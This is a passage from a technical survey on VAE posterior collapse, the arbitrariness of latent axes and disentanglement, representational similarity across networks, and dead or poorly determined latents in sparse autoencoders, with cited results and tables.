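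Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to nonlinear VAEs in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They found that the fully collapsed solution is stable when βs² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, where β is the weight of the KL term. The predicted threshold was s² = 23.78 for photographs reduced to 8 × 8 grey pixels, and β = 22.15 for a convolutional VAE on Fashion-MNIST. In both cases the KL divergence reached zero near the predicted threshold.

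Keeping the noise variance below the threshold does not guarantee that a model avoids collapse, although Li and colleagues call their criterion independent of architecture. In the two-point example of Dai and colleagues, the noise variance at the collapsed solution is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 2, so by the criterion that solution should be unstable, yet it is a local optimum. The derivation assumes that the decoder's output can change freely, but a real network can change its output only through its weights.

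Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of the noise level in nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents, trained on handwritten digits. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 for at least 99% of images. When the noise variance was fixed at 10, 90% of the latents collapsed, compared with 27% at a variance of 1 and none at 0.01. When the noise level was learned, the result still depended on its starting value. Runs that started at a variance of 10 ended with 74% of latents collapsed, and runs that started at 0.001 ended with 27%, although their final variances were similar (1.32 and 1.21). The runs with the best ELBO had 48% of latents collapsed, so fewer collapsed latents did not necessarily mean a better model.

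A KL weight that is far too high can go unnoticed for years. Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), a widely used method for teaching robots from demonstrations, has a latent that should capture differences between the demonstrations. Kang (2026) points out in *The Latent That Never Was* that the original training command sets the KL weight to 10. At that weight, each nat of KL divergence (about 1.44 bits) adds 10 to the loss, while the entire reconstruction error is about 0.09. Even perfect reconstruction would offset the penalty for less than 0.01 nats.

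On ACT's own tasks, Kang found that the latent did little to improve reconstruction at any nonzero KL weight tested. Policies trained with random noise in place of the encoder's output passed a cube between grippers in 74.0% of trials, compared with 74.4% for policies trained with the encoder. The original ACT paper had reported that removing the encoder cut the average success rate on two tasks from 35% to 2%. Over ten pairs of new runs with the original code and images, Kang measured a drop of 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7.0-point gain to a 13.6-point drop. This interval is consistent with a modest benefit from the encoder, but it excludes the 33-point benefit originally reported.

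### Collapse that the theorem does not cover

Strong decoders, lagging encoders and poor local optima can all lead to parameters at which p(x|z) does not depend on z. The theorem applies to such parameters however training reached them. It does not apply when the true posterior is informative but the encoder still outputs the prior. He and colleagues observed this mismatch as a temporary stage early in training, but an encoder that can represent only simple distributions can make it permanent.

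For example, suppose the latents are two fair coins and the data record whether they match, with a 20% chance of error. After the record "match", the exact posterior gives probability 0.4 to each matching pair and 0.1 to each of the others, compared with 0.25 for every pair under the prior. If the encoder must treat the coins as independent, as a standard VAE's encoder treats its latents, then its best output with this decoder is the prior. A confident guess of two heads raises the KL term by 2 bits but improves the reconstruction term by only 1 bit, and less confident guesses also raise the KL term by more than they improve reconstruction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither their theorem nor their remedy deals with this kind of collapse.

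### Remedies and their costs

The oldest remedies weaken the KL term. He et al. compared several of them with their own method on a set of Yahoo texts, using 32 latents and averaging over five runs. Lower values in the first column mean a better fit.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | KL divergence | Information about the input | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model without latents | 328.0 | – | – | – |
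| Standard VAE | 329.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL weight raised gradually to 1 | 328.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

Raising the weight gradually did not prevent collapse. Dai and colleagues explain that this can happen because the noise level that suits networks that reconstruct badly is high, whatever the schedule. A fixed weight of 0.2 kept the latents active but made the fit worse. It also produced a KL divergence of 19.1 nats for only 3.3 nats of information, because most of the divergence came from the gap between the distribution of codes and the prior. The extra encoder updates avoided both problems but made training 2 to 4 times slower. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) offers a faster fix, which normalises the encoder's output and takes about as long to train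 as an ordinary VAE.

Another approach sets a minimum for the KL divergence. The "free bits" method stops penalising a latent once its divergence falls below a threshold, and delta-VAEs use a prior that the encoder cannot reproduce. A minimum divergence does not guarantee that the latents carry information about the data, because an encoder can meet it with a constant output.

Demisse's λ-VAE reduces the standard deviation of the noise that reaches the decoder from σ to σ^λ, with λ above 1, but still computes the KL penalty from σ. On black-and-white handwritten digits, this cut the number of collapsed latents from 16 of 30 to 1. With σ near 0.4 and an average λ of 5.3, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the model is almost a deterministic autoencoder. Images decoded from random draws of the prior were worse at this strong setting than at a milder one. The objective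 is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log p(x), because the penalty is computed for more noise than the decoder receives. Its likelihood scores are therefore hard to compare with those of a standard VAE.

Wang and colleagues change the decoder instead. Their latent-identifiable VAE has an injective decoder, so two different codes never produce the same output distribution. They build the decoder from Brenier maps, which are gradients of convex functions, with a matrix between them that adds dimensions without merging any codes. p(x|z) therefore can't be constant in z, which makes exact collapse impossible.

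In tests with a nine-layer decoder, the share of active latents rose from 10% to 100% on Fashion-MNIST and from 2% to 100% on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The fit to new images also improved. The share rose from zero to 80% on Yahoo texts and 70% on Yelp texts, with little change in fit, and the method of He and colleagues fitted both slightly better. The guarantee ensures that the decoder responds to every latent, but the response can be very weak, which may explain why some latents remained inactive. Training also takes more computation because it requires gradients of gradients. Wang and colleagues estimate that the computation may grow with the square of the number of parameters. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, try to avoid a special architecture by adding a loss term inspired by injective functions.

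Dai and colleagues note that if a model has more latents than it needs to represent the data, the extra ones should collapse, and forcing them to affect the output would make the model worse. An injective decoder's output depends on every latent, so its users have to choose the number of latents more carefully.

### Latents that are only partly determined

A latent that has not collapsed may still be mostly noise. Suppose a mixture model has three equally likely clusters, and the second and third are identical. The posterior differs from the prior, because a data point shows whether it came from the first cluster, so the label has not collapsed. But if the point did not come from the first cluster, the second and third labels are equally likely. The input determines 0.92 of the label's 1.58 bits.

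An injective decoder would rule out identical clusters but not overlapping ones. Different codes would give different distributions of data, but a single data point could still be plausible under many of them. In the linear model with w = 1 and s = 1, the decoder is injective, yet half of the latent's variance is noise. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) connects collapse to the same problem in factor analysis, a much older method, where the data leave each individual's scores partly undetermined even if the model is correct. It argues that this indeterminacy spreads through the layers of a deep model and makes collapse more likely with each layer.

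The theorem also takes the parameters as given. Wang and colleagues stress that making the latents identifiable in their sense does not make the whole model identifiable. Two training runs can avoid collapse and fit the data equally well, yet produce latents with different meanings.

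## Why the axes of a latent space are often arbitrary

Two equally good VAEs can learn different latents. In the simplest case, one latent space is a rotation of the other, so both hold the same information about the input, but their coordinates stand for different things.

### Rotating a code by 45 degrees

Suppose a VAE for portraits has two latents, a for how broadly the person smiles and b for how far the head turns. Under the prior they follow independent standard bell curves, so the density of a code depends only on a² + b², its squared distance from the origin. Now build a second model whose encoder rotates every code by 45 degrees:

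a′ = (a − b)/√2 and b′ = (a + b)/√2.

Its decoder first reverses the rotation, using a = (a′ + b′)/√2 and b = (b′ − a′)/√2, and then works like the original decoder.

For a photograph with a = 1.8 and b = 0.6, the second model's code is a′ = 0.85 and b′ = 1.70. The second decoder converts these numbers back to 1.8 and 0.6 and draws the same face. Both codes have a squared distance of 3.6 from the origin, so the prior gives them the same density. Because this holds for every code, random draws from the prior produce the same distribution of portraits in both models, and no number of extra portraits would favour one model over the other.

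The individual latents do differ between the two models, though. If the smile broadens by one unit, a rises by 1 and b does not change, while a′ and b′ both rise by 0.71. Across the prior, each of the new latents has a correlation of 0.71 with the smile and either 0.71 or −0.71 with the turn of the head, so a researcher who inspects either latent alone will find a mixture. Adding a′ to b′ and dividing by √2 still recovers the smile exactly. A linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of all the latents, would therefore work equally well on both models.

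Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees. A latent space with a hundred dimensions has 4,950 pairs of axes, and each pair can rotate in its own plane.

### The impossibility theorem

The bell curve is a special case because rotation does not change it. Suppose instead that both latents are uniform between 0 and 1, so that the codes fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the coordinates are no longer independent because a point at the far left or right corner has to be at middle height. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates independent. If the decoder is linear and the latents don't follow bell curves, this recovers the original axes up to order, sign and scale.

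With nonlinear decoders, the axes can again be arbitrary. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone does not identify the components of a nonlinear mixture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about disentanglement, the property that each latent tracks one factor behind the data. For any prior with two or more independent continuous latents, infinitely many reversible maps leave the prior unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one.

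The proof builds such a map out of a rotation. Take the point (0.9, 0.5) in the square:

1. Replace each coordinate by the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve. This gives (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91).
3. Convert each coordinate back to a percentile, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

The codes follow a two-dimensional bell curve after the first step, so the rotation does not change their distribution. The last step makes them uniform over the square again. For a prior of another shape, one extra conversion at each end is enough.

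Suppose a method has found a perfectly disentangled representation of some data. The same data could have come from scrambled versions of the factors it found, and if those are the true factors, the representation is completely entangled. Because the method uses only the data, it cannot be right in both cases, even with unlimited data.

The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it does not account for structure in real data, which may lead some models to favour the disentangled solution. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of finding that solution without assumptions about both the model and the data.

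### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the leading methods of the time, training six variants of the VAE on seven image datasets. They used six regularisation strengths per method and 50 seeds per setting, which gave more than 12,000 models in total. All the datasets came with known factors, such as the position of a shape, so the team could score how well each model separated those factors.

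The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores, averaged over datasets and scoring rules. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases a poor setting scored higher than a good one because of the seed. The study fixed the six strengths in advance, so a method that needed other values may have looked worse than it was.

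The lucky runs were also hard to identify, because disentanglement scores require the true factors, which are unknown in any real application. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO were not reliable substitutes. A setting chosen by its score on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 54.9% of trials when it was tested on another dataset with a different disentanglement score.

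These results do not show that free rotation caused the spread between seeds. Runs could also have ended in different local optima or with different numbers of active latents. The VAEs in the experiment also had less freedom to rotate than the theorem suggests.

### How an ordinary VAE chooses its axes

Rolínek and colleagues proved that rotation leaves the ELBO unchanged, just like the likelihood, as long as the encoder's noise can rotate along with the code. In a standard VAE it can't, because the encoder outputs one σ per latent, so the noise in different latents is always independent. If σ is 0.1 for one latent and 0.5 for the other, a 45-degree rotation gives the noise a correlation of −0.92, which the encoder cannot produce.

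Rotating the axes can increase the error, as in the earlier example of a precision budget, where the noise error is 50σₐ² + 3σ_b². With the product of the two standard deviations fixed at 1, the smallest possible error is 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4, because neither latent is now unimportant enough to encode much less precisely.

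However, rotating the original axes by about 5 degrees reduces the error slightly, to its minimum of 23.2, because the decoder's responses to the two latents are then at right angles. Principal component analysis would give the same axes. For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version, in which the best solution has perpendicular responses around each code.

One experiment tested the explanation by giving the encoder correlated noise, which removes the penalty on rotation. On dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. So independent noise helps, although 0.33 is still far from full disentanglement.

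The pull also disappears when the factors matter equally. Rolínek and colleagues trained linear VAEs on points from a square with one side stretched by different amounts. The last column gives the extra noise error of a code that is 45 degrees off, calculated from the error formula above.

| Ratio of the sides | Disentanglement score | Extra error at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0% |
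| 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 8.3% |

With equal sides, four restarts produced four different rotations. With a ratio of 1.5, almost every run found the right axes.

This mechanism depends on the variance along each direction, not on what the directions mean. If the direction of greatest variance in a set of portraits mixed smiling with head turning, a VAE could learn that mixture as an axis in every run. Its axes would be reproducible but would not match anything a person would name.

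### Extra information that fixes the axes

One remedy is to use an auxiliary variable, which is observed alongside each input. Wang and colleagues cite Khemakhem and colleagues for this approach. Suppose each portrait is labeled as taken in a studio or at a party, and smiles and head turns are independent within both groups. Smiles and head turns each have variance 1 in the studio, but at parties the variance of smiles is 4. After a 45-degree rotation, the latents are still uncorrelated in the studio but have a correlation of 0.6 at parties. Requiring independence within both groups therefore rules out the rotation.

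The label fixes the axes in this example only because it changes the two variances by different factors. If parties raised both variances to 4, or changed only the averages, the rotated latents would be independent in both groups and the data would still not determine the axes. Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, help in the same way, with the environment as the label. Latents whose variances keep the same proportions everywhere can still rotate among themselves. This example covers only rotations, and ruling out the nonlinear maps in the impossibility theorem takes more variation between groups.

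Interventions give more direct evidence. If a photographer asks the sitter to smile and keeps everything else the same, the difference between the codes for the photos before and after is the smile direction, whichever axes the model uses. Factors that nobody changes separately can still be mixed together in the code.

Preferring sparse codes helps identify the original axes if most factors are absent from most inputs. A portrait with a smile of 2 and no head turn has the code (2, 0), which becomes (1.41, 1.41) after the 45-degree rotation, so the original axes need fewer active latents. Sparsity does little to separate factors that always occur together. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this preference for sparse codes, but it determines their features only under conditions that a later section describes.

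Even when these methods succeed, the harmless freedom to change the latents' order, sign and often scale remains.

### Limiting how much the decoder can distort

An assumption about the decoder can replace extra data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that the VAE example has already shown to be separate. Representations are statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same ones up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if they match the real factors behind the data.

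The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues covers two runs that end with exactly the same outputs. If both decoders preserve distances, so that codes one unit apart give outputs one unit apart, then the codes in the two runs can differ only by rotations, reflections and shifts. If the decoders may stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the codes can differ further by an amount proportional to √(2L + L²). That factor is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so even mild distortion weakens the guarantee considerably. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the decoders is difficult to check in a real network.

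The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the scrambling map for the square stretches some regions and squeezes others, and a decoder that nearly preserves distances could not undo that. A rotation preserves every distance, so this constraint does not rule it out, and Nelson and colleagues remove the rotation afterwards by applying ICA to the codes. On synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA separated the known factors about as well as the best specialised methods. But ICA works only on non-Gaussian codes, and a VAE's KL term pushes the codes towards a Gaussian. Concluding that the recovered latents are the real factors also requires assuming that the process that generated the data nearly preserves distances.

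### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires identical outputs, which separate training runs almost never produce. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines outputs that are only close. It studies the last layer of classifiers and language models, where the network multiplies the input's code by a vector for each label or token and turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities.

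If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their codes and label vectors span the whole space, then one model's codes are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The transformation can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, so individual coordinates are even less fixed than in the VAE example.

The conclusion fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Two classifiers can each have codes that form one cluster per label, arranged in a circle, but with the clusters in different orders. For some orders, no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. The order affects only the probabilities of wrong labels, and these shrink towards zero as the label vectors get longer and both models become more confident. In a simulation, the KL divergence between two such models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while their mean canonical correlation,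 which is 1 for codes that match up to a linear transformation, stayed at about 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional codes. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the two classifiers' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Fitting ten labels into two dimensions also forces an arbitrary choice of neighbours that a larger space might avoid. In a separate test on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

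A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that if the logits of two models are close enough on average, their codes must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no probability is tiny. When every probability is at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most

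(4 (ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be no larger than 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 then allows a squared logit distance of up to 23,000, so the bound is useless for a language model.

This affects distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, usually by minimising KL divergence. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data and images, students that matched the teacher's logits kept more of the concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. A student trained on KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose those concepts.

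### Whether separately trained networks converge

These constructions show what could happen, but much of the evidence from real networks suggests that they learn similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even between image models and text models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two faults in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. Wide networks score as similar even when their codes are unrelated, because some chance agreement is inevitable with many dimensions and few inputs. Deep networks' scores are also inflated, because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that its codes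 no longer corresponded to the other's, repeated the whole analysis many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. A measure of shared nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. As models become more capable, their representations therefore become more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in how far apart those inputs are.

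Neither measure depends on the axes, because rotating a network's codes leaves the pattern of similarities and the nearest neighbours unchanged. Two networks could therefore match perfectly on both measures without sharing a single coordinate. The comparison also involved different models, so it does not measure how much one model changes with its seed.

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang explain how training could make networks agree even when the loss does not require it. They study deep linear networks placed between fixed matrices. Most of the lowest-loss solutions for these networks do not agree with each other, but the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, leads it to only those that do. Still, the networks agree only up to a rotation, and the proof does not extend to nonlinear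 networks.

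## Dead latents and noise latents in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can contain dead latents, which never activate and so carry no information about the input. An unused latent in a VAE takes random values, but a dead latent in an SAE is always zero, so it adds no randomness to the code. Its dictionary direction is still random, because it is left over from the start of training.

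### How a latent dies

A latent's pre-activation is its value before the SAE sets most latents to zero: the dot product of the input h with the latent's encoder weights w, plus a bias. ReLU SAEs zero every latent with a negative pre-activation, and TopK SAEs zero all but the k largest. For the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², the gradients of a firing latent with value z and direction d are

−2z(h − ĥ) for d, and −2[d · (h − ĥ)]h for w.

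If the latent does not fire, both are zero. A latent that never fires on any input therefore gets no updates, and its direction stays where the initialisation or an early update left it, although a penalty on the weights, discussed in a later section, would still shrink them. That direction depends on the seed and hardly at all on the data. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with it, so a dead latent has no real counterpart in another run.

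Many latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to the mean of the activations. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with an initial weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant +10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. In a TopK SAE, latents with a small positive constant die too, because the latents with the largest constants take the k places on every input.

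The severity depends on γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Simon and colleagues derive that the share of latents whose pre-activations are negative on all of 100,000 samples is about

Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. This gives 0.001% for γ = 1 and 30% for γ = 8, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. With TopK the limit is far higher, at 99.2% for an SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 latents. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for the ReLU mechanism and 0.89 for the TopK one. That helps to explain why identical settings left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins.

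Training can revive some of these latents. In experiments on synthetic data, latents that were dead because TopK selected others usually recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the values of the firing latents shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations took much longer, because the bias vector that the SAE subtracts from every input had to move towards the mean first. For γ of 30 or more, this vector had moved only 50–70% of the way after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

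The remedy for dead latents is to start the bias vector at the centre of the activations. On AlphaFold 3, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

### How many latents die

The number of latents counted as dead depends on how long researchers wait for a latent to fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 10 million tokens. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses 12,500 training steps of 8,192 examples, or about 100 million examples. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses 1,000 training steps, which could mean 4 million or 131 million tokens, depending on the batch size.

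A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average, with independent firings, has a 90% chance of not firing for 1 million tokens, a 37% chance for 10 million and a less than 0.01% chance for 100 million. Firings often cluster in a few documents, which makes long gaps between them more likely. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, latents that counted as dead over 1 million samples still fired occasionally.

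Early reports of dead latents did not give a single rate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports many dead latents for MLP layers (the blocks between attention layers), even without a sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues found more dead latents with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training.

More latents died in larger SAEs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In tests by Gao's group, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With them, 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, or more than a million latents.

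By 2026, the rate of dead latents depended mostly on the model and the layer. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. They used activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. For many protein and vision models, most latents died even with the best settings, unless the bias started at the centre of the activations.

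### Restarting dead latents

Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents at four points during training. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and, for each dead latent, drew one input with probability proportional to its squared loss. They scaled this input to length 1 and used it as the latent's new direction. They used a shorter copy as the latent's encoder vector, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first. They also reset the latent's bias and the optimiser's record of past gradients.

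This "resampling" copies the latent's direction from a randomly chosen input in the data. It worked better than doing nothing or drawing new random weights, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss.

Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, that gives dead latents a gradient. AuxK computes an approximation ê of the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ using only the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations, and adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a weight of 1/32. This takes about 10% more compute. They also tied the initialisation, so each latent's encoder vector starts parallel to its dictionary direction. They credit most of the reduction in dead latents to these two changes. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) extends the auxiliary loss to latents that fire too rarely but are not yet dead.

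AuxK applies a ReLU before it computes ê, so it does not help a latent whose pre-activation is negative. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly stops more latents from falling below zero during training. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, 25% with AuxK, and almost none when the bias started at the centre.

### Low-dimensional activations

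Sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, have an unusually high proportion of dead latents. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link this to attention outputs varying mainly along a limited number of directions. They measure this with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. It equals the number of dimensions if the activations vary equally in every direction, and is lower if a few directions dominate. In several language models, the effective rank was around 60% of the maximum for attention outputs and around 90% for the residual stream.

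The table gives the share of dead latents in SAEs that Wang, Ge and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Each SAE had 64 active latents per token.

| Activations | Effective rank | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 67% | 76% | 83% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
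| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 42% | 55% | 67% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 19% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 42% | 57% | 67% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.08% |

For attention in layer 7, quadrupling the dictionary only doubled the number of live latents, from about 5,400 to 11,200. Effective rank separates attention from the residual stream but explains little else about death rates. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 differ by less than 1% in effective rank, yet with 32,768 latents, 8.0% were dead in layer 15 and 0.09% in layer 23.

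Wang, Ge and colleagues also tried a remedy called active subspace initialisation, which projects the random starting directions onto the directions along which the activations vary most, usually 768 of the 4,096. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made the SAEs worse, so the choice of subspace matters. With a million latents, the method still left many dead, and they added a second change.

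The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients. These become outdated while a latent is inactive, and the next update can then be large enough to deactivate it permanently. SparseAdam updates a latent's averages and weights only when its gradient is nonzero. Together, the two changes cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

The remedy worked, but that does not prove that low rank caused the dead latents, and Wang, Ge and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Their SAEs did not start from the mean of the activations, so the offset that Simon and colleagues describe may account for some of the dead latents. Projecting the starting directions could also reduce their alignment with the mean.

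Simon and colleagues found a clearer case in Evo 1, a model of DNA, where 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Even after they subtracted the mean, 73% of latents were dead at the start, because only those aligned with the few strong components ever reached the top k. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance along every component eliminated these deaths. But Simon and colleagues expect many latents to die this way only when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions, and the figure for attention outputs is 60%. The two groups compute effective rank differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something else contributes to the deaths in attention layers.

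### Whether a revived latent has learned anything

A latent only has to fire occasionally to stop counting as dead. On the attention outputs of layer 15, AuxK cut the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 55 out of 32,768. This roughly doubled the number of live latents but lowered the reconstruction error by only 3%.

The layer 7 results are stronger evidence that some revived latents do little to reduce error. The SAE trained with AuxK had 98 dead latents and an error of 0.298, while the one trained with active subspace initialisation had 5,308 dead latents and a lower error of 0.289. This comparison is indirect, because the auxiliary loss may also have affected latents that would have stayed alive without it. A more direct test would be to remove the revived latents from a trained SAE and measure the error again.

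Latents that never die seem to be more useful. Wang, Ge and colleagues had latents rated blind for how consistently they fired on one theme. Of 50 latents from a standard SAE, 30 scored 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 31 of 50 from an SAE with active subspace initialisation, even though the second SAE had far more live latents. Samples this small would reveal only a large difference.

SAEs trained on the protein model ESM3 can be tested against known biological concepts. With 2,048 latents, an ordinary SAE had a good match for 61 of 187 concepts, and one whose bias started at the centre had a good match for 100. Even with 8,192 latents, an ordinary SAE matched only 73.

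### Latents that fire but are poorly determined

The gradient for a latent's direction is proportional to its activation z, so a latent that fires rarely or weakly may stay close to its random starting direction. Anyone who saved the initial weights can check this by comparing the latent's initial and final directions. A random start is almost never close to a direction that matters in the data, so a latent that has learned a feature, even a rare one, should have moved a long way. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two directions would suggest that the data had little influence on the latent. The check does not work for resampled latents, because their starting directions come from the data. In SAEs with frozen random dictionaries, which a later section discusses, the directions never move from their random start.

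Training does update other latents, but from very few examples. Bricken and colleagues plotted how often the latents of one SAE fired and found two clusters, one near once per 100,000 tokens and the other near once per 10 million. Almost all latents in the first cluster were interpretable, and almost none in the second. In a training run of 8 billion examples, a latent in the second cluster would fire only about 800 times. Longer training killed more of these latents, so some of them were probably already dying.

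Bricken and colleagues also found rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary, so a low firing frequency alone does not show that a latent is noise. Latents that depend on the seed are also not always extremely rare. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, latents that reappeared in almost no other run fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in almost every run.

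A better test is to see what the latent fires on in new text. A latent for a little-used alphabet should keep firing on that alphabet, while one fitted to a handful of training examples should fire on unrelated tokens or not at all. The sample has to be large, because a latent in the rarer cluster fires about once in 10 million tokens.

Some rare latents are partly determined by the data. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare latents had different dictionary directions but nearly identical encoder vectors, so 95% of them fired together on one input. The shared encoder direction also appeared in runs with other seeds, which suggests that it reflects something in the language model, though Nanda could not work out what it represented.

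A third warning sign is weak alignment between a latent's encoder vector and its dictionary direction. The encoder vector determines which inputs make the latent fire, and when it fires, the latent adds its dictionary direction to the reconstruction. Each firing moves the dictionary direction towards the current error, so regular use should bring the two vectors closer. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, count a latent as alive only if the cosine similarity between its two vectors exceeds 0.1. In one of their SAEs, trained on handwritten digits with a penalty on large weights, the 250 best-aligned of 1,568 latents accounted for most of the reconstruction.

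A latent can represent a real feature even if its encoder and dictionary vectors are not perfectly aligned. Bricken and colleagues describe three latents for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary vectors are similar, but their encoder vectors are less so, which helps the SAE distinguish them. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and dictionary vectors was 0.5. For a rare but real feature, this similarity should be well above chance, about 0.04 in 512 dimensions, and removing the feature should increase the error on the tokens where it fires.

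High alignment is less conclusive than low alignment. With tied initialisation, a latent's encoder and decoder directions start with a cosine similarity of 1 and stay there if the latent never fires, so a dead latent can pass the test with a perfect score. Passing also does not guarantee that a latent can be interpreted. In a language-model SAE that Jedryszek and Crook trained with a weight penalty, 115 of 300 sampled latents passed the threshold but received no valid explanation.

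### Dense latents that turned out to have functions

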